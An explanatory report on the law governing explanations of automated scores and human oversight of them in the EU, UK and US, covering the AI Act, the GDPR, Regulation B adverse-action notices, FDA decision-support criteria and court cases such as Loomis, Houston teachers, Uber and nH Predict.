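The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. In October 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) described the Act's harmonised standards as still under development.

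The Commission proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standard is ready.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, and the amendment requires these to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well. The amendment set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law, but none for the guidelines on oversight. Until the standard and the guidelines exist, a provider must decide for itself what "appropriate and proportionate" means for its overseers.

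### Does Article 86 already apply?

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. It does not cover AI in products, so it would not help a patient whose fracture an X-ray tool missed.

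On the wording of the Act, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which also lists the exceptions. The postponed rules are all in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment did not change it.

Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk has also been postponed. A deployer could therefore still argue that, legally, no such system exists before December 2027. This is not very convincing, because Article 86 identifies the systems by pointing to Annex III, which anyone can read today.

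The other objection comes from the transitional rule behind the last column of the table, and it is harder to answer. Under that rule, the whole Regulation, apart from its prohibitions, applies to operators of an older high-risk system only if the system's design changes significantly after the starting date. Every stand-alone system now in use counts as older. Read literally, the rule would leave a claimant almost nobody to use Article 86 against before December 2027. A court might avoid this result because it makes the article's own starting date pointless and because a deployer can explain a decision without redesigning anything. But until a court rules on this, the claimant may be unable to enforce her right even though it is formally in force.

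It is also uncertain how much the deployer must explain. The article covers decisions "on the basis of" a system's output, while Recital 171, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers more narrowly to decisions "based mainly upon" it. A recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot override the article. Even so, the difference gives a benefits office a reason to insist that its caseworker made the decision and that the score was only one factor.

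If Article 86 does apply, it may help the overseer indirectly, because an office that must explain the main elements of a decision needs a caseworker who can name them. But the office might try to meet this duty by saying "a risk score selected your claim for review, and an officer then found undeclared income". That gives the system's role and the main element of the decision without explaining why the score was high.

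### When the score itself is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

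Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the caseworker's signature alone does not take her decision outside this rule, because token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank made the decisions.

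The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would struggle to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court treated this as a gap in the applicant's protection. An overseer who is given only a conclusion is in the same position as the bank.

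The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". A bank's rate of agreement with the scores is useful evidence but can mislead, because even a careful loan officer would agree most of the time with a score that is usually right. The bank's decisions in cases where the rest of the file supported a different outcome would be more informative. *SCHUFA* also concerned a score that one company supplied to another. If a benefits office builds its own model, the question is still whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful. An Amsterdam appeal court had asked this about Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers.

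Baum and Laux point out that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act seem to require different things. The natural reading of Article 22 is that a person must be in the loop. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which someone on the loop can provide. They think Article 14 may therefore protect people better.

### What explanation the person can demand

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this includes an explanation of the person's own case. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still says the GDPR primarily grants rights to information about automated processes, but not a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

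The Court of Justice settled much of this in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

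The word "actually" means that a plausible general account of credit scoring fails this standard if it does not match what happened to her data, so the Court in effect requires a faithful explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a controller that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, rather than the controller, then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, which may not include the secret part. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

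Günther and colleagues illustrate a weakness in the Court's suggestion about different data with an invented loan applicant. She is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank rejects her and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. With a complex model, the bank may reject her again, because the advice held only for someone aged 32, or only for a balance close to $14,000. The explanation was true, but it did not support her conclusion that saving up to $14,000 would get her the loan. Günther and colleagues propose that the provider attach a card stating which changes would leave the advice valid and which might not. A loan officer could use the same card to judge how fragile the result is.

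Under these judgments, a claimant can demand a true account of how a machine reached its result if the machine decided alone. Oddly, her right is less certain if a caseworker decided with the help of the same machine. Article 15 requires this information "at least" for solely automated decisions, which leaves open what the claimant can demand in other cases. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for decisions like hers, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, but it has the problems described above. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* gives the caseworker any rights. Günther and colleagues still cited *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* in October 2026 for the explanation that the GDPR requires.

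Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The EU has not yet adopted the parts of the Digital Omnibus package that contain this proposal. According to usd AG's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on those parts should come in the first half of 2027.

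### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. The new rules are more permissive than the EU's because an organisation that provides certain safeguards can usually make significant decisions by machine alone, even if they don't meet one of the three exceptions in the EU's Article 22.

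Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A fraud score is profiling, so an office that relies heavily on one will find it harder to show that its caseworker made the decision.

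Article 22B keeps stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health data. A significant decision that uses such data can be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about any significant solely automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

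The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), drafted guidance on automated decisions under the new law in March 2026. A draft shows how the regulator reads the law but can still change, so an organisation should check for a final version before relying on it. The ICO set out its basic tests of human involvement earlier, in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which it last revised substantially in 2023:

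- Reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely.
- They must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.
- They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, considering all the available input data and other relevant factors.

Under the same guidance, either automation bias or a lack of interpretability can turn a supposedly assisted decision into a solely automated one. Reviewers who cannot understand how the system reached its output may simply agree with it. The guidance comes closer than the wording of the AI Act to requiring context for each case, because the caseworker cannot weigh up and interpret 0.82 if that is all she has.

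A decision that fails these tests can still be lawful in the UK. If the claim involves no sensitive data, the office could accept that its decisions are solely automated and offer the safeguards in Article 22C. It would then need someone with the context the caseworker lacked, who can properly reconsider a contested decision. A disability benefit claim involves sensitive health data, so unless the office has the claimant's explicit consent or meets the other condition in Article 22B, the decision is lawful only if the caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

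## When must lenders and clinicians see the basis of a recommendation?

US requirements differ by field. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its specific reasons, and bank regulators advise large banks to have independent experts challenge their models. In medicine, developers can avoid medical-device regulation for some decision-support software by letting clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. Only the medical rule is written for the person who receives a recommendation and must decide whether to follow it.

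### From a score to a refusal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in the U.S. Code, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. The lender must normally tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The statement must give the specific reasons for the refusal, according to the text on OpenJurist. Congress wanted lenders to do more than tell people they had failed to meet the lender's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives examples of reasons such as a recent change of job or too much existing debt.

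The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender may not simply tell the applicant that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal policy. It can put the reasons in the refusal notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

Suppose Nadia applies for a car loan. The lender's scorecard gives points for five factors and requires a total of 200. Nadia gets 145.

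| Factor | Nadia's points | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 45 | 42 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 50 | 48 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 30 | 38 |
| Savings | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Repayment record | 70 | 64 | 75 |
| Total | 145 | 204 | 225 |

The lender can identify the principal reasons by finding the factors on which Nadia fell furthest below the applicants who barely passed. These are her time in the job (25 points below) and her debt (20). The official commentary also allows the lender to compare her with all applicants, which puts her length of residence first (23 points below) and her time in the job second (22). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send different notices about the same refusal, depending on the method it uses. If it gives three, both methods produce the same three reasons.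 The commentary doesn't set a number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

Now suppose the lender's file shows that Nadia started her job four months ago. She has actually worked there for six years, but the company changed its name in the spring. If the notice gave only "145 out of a required 200", she would not know that the file was wrong. Once she reads "time in current job" among the reasons, she can send in her old payslips.

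A valid notice can still tell the applicant little. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. The lender must name the actual factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

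The stated reasons must also be the actual ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and sufficient income because it doubted that the income would continue. The journal suggests wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". The bank should not cite "insufficient income", which would be inaccurate, or "immigration status", which was not the reason.

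None of this guarantees that a loan officer sees the reasons before she decides, because the software can print them straight onto the letter. If an officer decides without a scoring system, the stated reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that she actually reviewed. Some lenders send an officer the applications with borderline scores, in what the commentary calls a "gray band". If she refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the scoring and her own review. An officer who merely went along with a borderline score would have no reasons of her own to put in the notice. Lenders don't have to give reasons for approvals, so the rule doesn't help her catch a loan that the model should have refused.

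### Do the circulars on complex algorithms still stand?

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the Bureau's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

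Lenders and applicants have lost a plain official statement that complicated models are not exempt, but the duty survives because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes such an exception. The commentary still required accurate reasons in August 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender does not satisfy the duty by ticking the closest reason on the form, so that rule doesn't depend on the 2023 circular either.

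That statement would still be useful, because the commentary's two methods assume a scorecard like Nadia's, with separate points for each factor. In a machine-learning model, the effect of a short time in the job may depend on her debt, her savings and hundreds of other inputs, so that factor may have no separate points to subtract. The lender may use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of the commentary's two, but it is unclear what that means for a model to which neither applies directly. Whether software can extract true reasons from such a model is a separate technical problem.

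The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. None of the three main changes described in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* concerns refusal notices, but one affects what an applicant can do with a notice. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not prohibit neutral criteria that disadvantage a protected group, unless the lender intends them as a proxy. So an applicant might learn from a notice about a factor that works heavily against one group, yet have no claim that the Bureau recognises. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026 while a lawsuit against them continued, according to the National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*, and a court may yet reject the Bureau's reading.

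### Effective challenge

A refusal notice can reveal a mistake in one applicant's file, but because each applicant sees only her own result, it is much less likely to reveal that a model underrates everyone who has recently changed jobs. Banks look for such faults through model risk management. Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model, from development through use, and get it changed where necessary.

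US regulators set out this idea in guidance in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The current text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under it, the challengers need:

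- enough expertise to criticise the model
- enough independence to stay objective
- enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change.

These overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer, but the challenger reviews the model, not individual loans. She assesses whether its design and assumptions are sound, compares its predictions with what later happened, and keeps checking as customers and markets change. For example, if the model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, she can have the bank recalibrate it.

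In lending, this comparison misses wrong refusals, because the bank learns whether the people it accepted repay but never whether Nadia would have. The notice can reveal a wrong refusal more easily than validation can, because it prompts the one person who knows the facts to object.

When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code, data or method. The agencies still advise the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. They don't insist on a full theoretical account, and for some models they consider measures of interpretability or comparison with other models more practical.

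The guidance is a weak legal safeguard. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. If a bank used a language model to draft credit recommendations, the guidance would not cover the model, but Regulation B would still require the bank to give true reasons for each refusal.

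On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners that covers generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) calls these systems "Super Intelligence", its current term for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The framework applies to credit decisions, among other uses, and includes human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls and independent challenge. The strictness of the controls should depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can initiate payments may need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

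The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations. Examiners can still put pressure on a bank by asking questions. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that regulators had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and were also asking about human oversight.

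### The independent-review test in medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet all four statutory criteria:

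1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

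Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device. Its developer can still sell it lawfully, but may first need FDA clearance or approval. A tool that reads X-rays fails the first criterion no matter how well its developer explains the basis of its recommendations. The law therefore lets developers of some kinds of software avoid device regulation if they make that basis available, but it does not give every clinician a right to see it.

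To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain it and what quality it must have
- how the developer built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
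- relevant facts about this patient and what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted inputs.

This is close to the context the caseworker lacked when she saw only 0.82. The FDA also thinks it helps a clinician to see how the software applied its logic to her patient. A developer should supply adequate background even if the software is complex or proprietary, but should put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. These are recommendations, and a developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. In some cases, the developer may have to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation.

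One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It meets the criterion because it identifies the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches them, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. Another example suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and clinicians have time to consider its advice, but it fails the criterion. Clinicians cannot tell which facts it took from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the recommendation, and they don't have enough detail about the data to judge whether its results apply to their own patients.

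### One recommendation, or no time to check it

Before 2026, exempt software could only offer a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. It gives the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

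There is a case for this change, because requiring developers to pad a list with unsuitable drugs does not make the doctor better informed. But a list reminds her that she has a choice. A single answer is easier to accept without thinking, so the fourth criterion becomes more important. The developer also has to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a mistake could hide the right treatment from the doctor.

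The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it provides a full explanation. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can also lead a clinician to miss a problem because no alert appeared.

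Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has moved its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. Urgency fits better under the fourth, since a lack of time affects the doctor's ability to check a recommendation whether it contains one option or five. But the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", and its examples cover only some cases. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can benefit from the policy on single recommendations, while software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. The examples leave unclear whether the policy could cover software that predicts an event next week.

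### Whom each explanation serves

| | Loan applicant | Bank's validators | Treating clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Her own refusal | The model across many cases | This patient, and how the developer tested the software |
| When she gets it | After the decision | Usually before first use, then during use | Before the decision |
| What she can do with it | Correct a fact, reapply or complain | Have the model changed or its use limited | Follow or reject the recommendation |
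| Legal force | Binding duty | Non-binding guidance | Condition for an exemption |

An explanation that works for one of these people may be useless to another. Nadia, for example, could do little with a validation report on the scorecard. If a doctor received a Regulation B-style notice that read "age, kidney function", she would not know whether each factor counted for or against the recommendation, or whether the figures were current.

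The loan officer is the person in lending most like the treating clinician, but neither Regulation B nor the model-risk guidance entitles her to see the basis of a score before she acts on it. Cost is a poor excuse for withholding it, because her bank must already be able to give the principal reasons for each refusal and, if it follows the guidance, will also have studied the model's limits. The bank could show her both, along with the inputs and a warning about any missing information.

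### The comparison with unexplained medicines

Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before researchers learned how it relieves pain, and nobody fully knows how lithium steadies mood in people with bipolar disorder. If good trials are enough to justify prescribing these drugs, it may seem inconsistent to require an explanation from an AI system that has also done well in trials. Requiring one could even harm patients if hospitals chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain.

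This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation of how a model works, but the FDA does not require one. A developer may rely on machine learning and describe its approach in general terms. The argument is much weaker against requiring context, because a doctor who prescribes lithium has a lot of context. Trials have shown whom the drug helps and how often. She knows which condition it treats, which doses are dangerous and which other drugs are unsafe to combine with it, and she can measure its level in the patient's blood.

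A trial also supports a drug and a model in somewhat different ways. Every lithium tablet of a given strength is meant to be the same, whereas a model produces a new claim about each patient from that patient's record. If someone entered a patient's weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the recommendation may be wrong even though the trial measured the model's accuracy correctly. The doctor needs to see the inputs for much the same reason that she needs the blood test. She can also check whether the model has already taken account of, say, a family history that worries her, which she may otherwise count twice or not at all.

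The comparison gives some reason to doubt that each recommendation needs an explanation. Doctors usually cannot say why lithium worked for one patient and failed for another, yet they prescribe it responsibly. If a trial showed that clinicians using a model made better decisions without seeing its key variables, the FDA's objection to the mammogram software would be somewhat weaker. The device route allows for such evidence, and urgent alarms have to go through it anyway.

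Trial evidence cannot replace reasons as easily in lending. Even if a study proved that the scorecard predicts defaults very well, the lender would still have the wrong starting date for Nadia's job.

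## How have courts and legislators responded to unexplained scores?

Courts have disagreed about whether an institution may act on a score that nobody involved can explain. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider such a score at sentencing, with warnings. A year later, a federal judge in Texas let teachers challenge scores that could get them fired. In 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber's staff had added little to its software's decisions. A Minnesota case about predictions of how long patients need care is still undecided. Newer rules describe what human overseers have to do, but they would not help most of the people in these cases.

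### Houston's teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district judged its teachers partly by their pupils' test results. It bought the calculation from a software company, SAS. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes the method. SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was, to produce an index. A teacher whose index fell below −2 got the lowest of five ratings.

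Suppose a teacher's pupils progressed 3 points less than expected. If the standard error is 1.5, her index is −2.0 and she gets the second-lowest rating. If it is 1.4, her index is −2.1 and she gets the lowest. She has no way to check either number.

The district could not check the scores either, because SAS kept its code secret from the district as well as from the teachers. The district never audited the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. Their expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It said it would have to pay to reanalyze all its teachers, which might change everyone else's results.

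The district had made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In court, it argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith replied that, given these policies, it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the scores, which the district denied. If the allegation was true, the human judgment that was supposed to balance the scores was partly based on them.

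Under the US Constitution, a public employer that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected job must explain its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error. Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. Their samples had been destroyed, so the men could not have them retested. The appeal court held that a general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy was then to overturn the district's policy.

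Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the ruling protected a teacher's chance to find a miscalculation but did not entitle her to a better measure. It was also not a final judgment, because Smith had only refused to dismiss the remaining claim before a trial. The parties then settled. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

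### Eric Loomis's risk score

Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the risk assessment the judge saw. Three bars, each on a scale from 1 to 10, showed high scores for Loomis's risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The assessment also listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests, but it did not show how much each answer counted. An expert for the defence pointed out that the judge did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin,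 New York or California.

The background report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that because Northpointe kept its method secret, he could not be sure his sentence rested on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, could check the 21 answers, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. The judge had also said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence.

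Neither of the court's main points is very strong. All 21 answers can be correct while the formula gives one of them far too much weight, and Loomis had no way of finding out whether it did. The secrecy also hampered the appeal, because the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender and the court had to rule without settling the question. The judge's assurance is weak because someone who has already seen a score cannot easily know what he would have decided without it.

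The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment must warn that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors
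- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring
- the tool was developed for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge the system's known limits, which are part of the context that the benefits caseworker lacked. But the warnings are the same for every defendant, so they cannot help the judge tell which scores are wrong. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not take into account. A judge who reads the five warnings still does not know whether the defendant is one of that 10%. *Criminal Law Recent Case*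 (2017), in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that neither the court nor the defendant learned how the tool had produced its assessment.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must also put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

### Uber's reviewers

In Amsterdam, the dispute was about whether a human had decided to close several Uber drivers' accounts. Uber had closed them because it determined that the drivers had committed fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers received a notice, had no personal contact with the company and lost a significant part of their income. They asked Uber for information about the decisions. A driver can deny fraud without knowing which trip looked suspicious, but he cannot explain the trip.

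Uber argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply because its staff had reviewed what the software flagged, so the decisions were not solely automated. The lower court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned its ruling on 4 April 2023 after finding that the reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. The appeal court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, counts the judgment among three that day in which the court largely granted requests from Uber and Ola drivers for information about the companies' algorithms.

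The drivers won, but Uber did not give them their explanation straight away. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

The appeal court did not hold that every staff review of an automated decision is symbolic. A company might have a stronger case if its records showed that reviewers had examined the evidence and sometimes cleared drivers the software had flagged.

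### The nH Predict litigation

Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private "Medicare Advantage" plans. If a patient goes from hospital to a nursing home to recover, the plan pays only while she meets Medicare's criteria, such as needing skilled care every day. naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages these stays for several insurers with a tool called nH Predict. According to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024), the tool matches a patient with similar ones in a database of 6 million, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Its output includes an estimated length of stay and a discharge date.

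For one patient, Frances Walter, the estimate was 16.6 days. Records obtained by Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, show that a naviHealth medical director cited this figure in asserting that she had recovered enough to fall outside Medicare's criteria. Two days later, her insurer refused to pay. An estimate based on other patients could not show whether Walter herself had recovered. Someone had to establish that from her condition and medical notes.

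STAT also reported that naviHealth set staff a target of keeping total stays within 1% of the predicted days and that employees who strayed from the predictions risked dismissal, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. If the predictions for 60 patients added up to 1,000 days, the total could run over by only ten. A nurse could still decide that one patient needed another two weeks, but she would miss the target unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

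UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and nursing homes. They can approve further care but not refuse it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review.

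Even on this account, the prediction influences when a patient's coverage is reviewed. A patient whose review falls on day 17 can lose her coverage two weeks earlier than one whose review falls on day 31, even if the physician never sees the prediction. Walter's records cast doubt on the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool. However, her insurer was Security Health Plan, another naviHealth client, and one patient's file cannot show how naviHealth usually handled UnitedHealth's cases.

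Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

The complaint's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to the newsletter, this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal,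 which would make 90% too high an estimate.

A federal inspector's report has a similar limit. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 95% of appealed nursing-home admission denials, but patients or providers appealed only 18% of denials, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). UnitedHealth maintains that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023. If so, the figures raise concern about denials in general but are not evidence about the tool.

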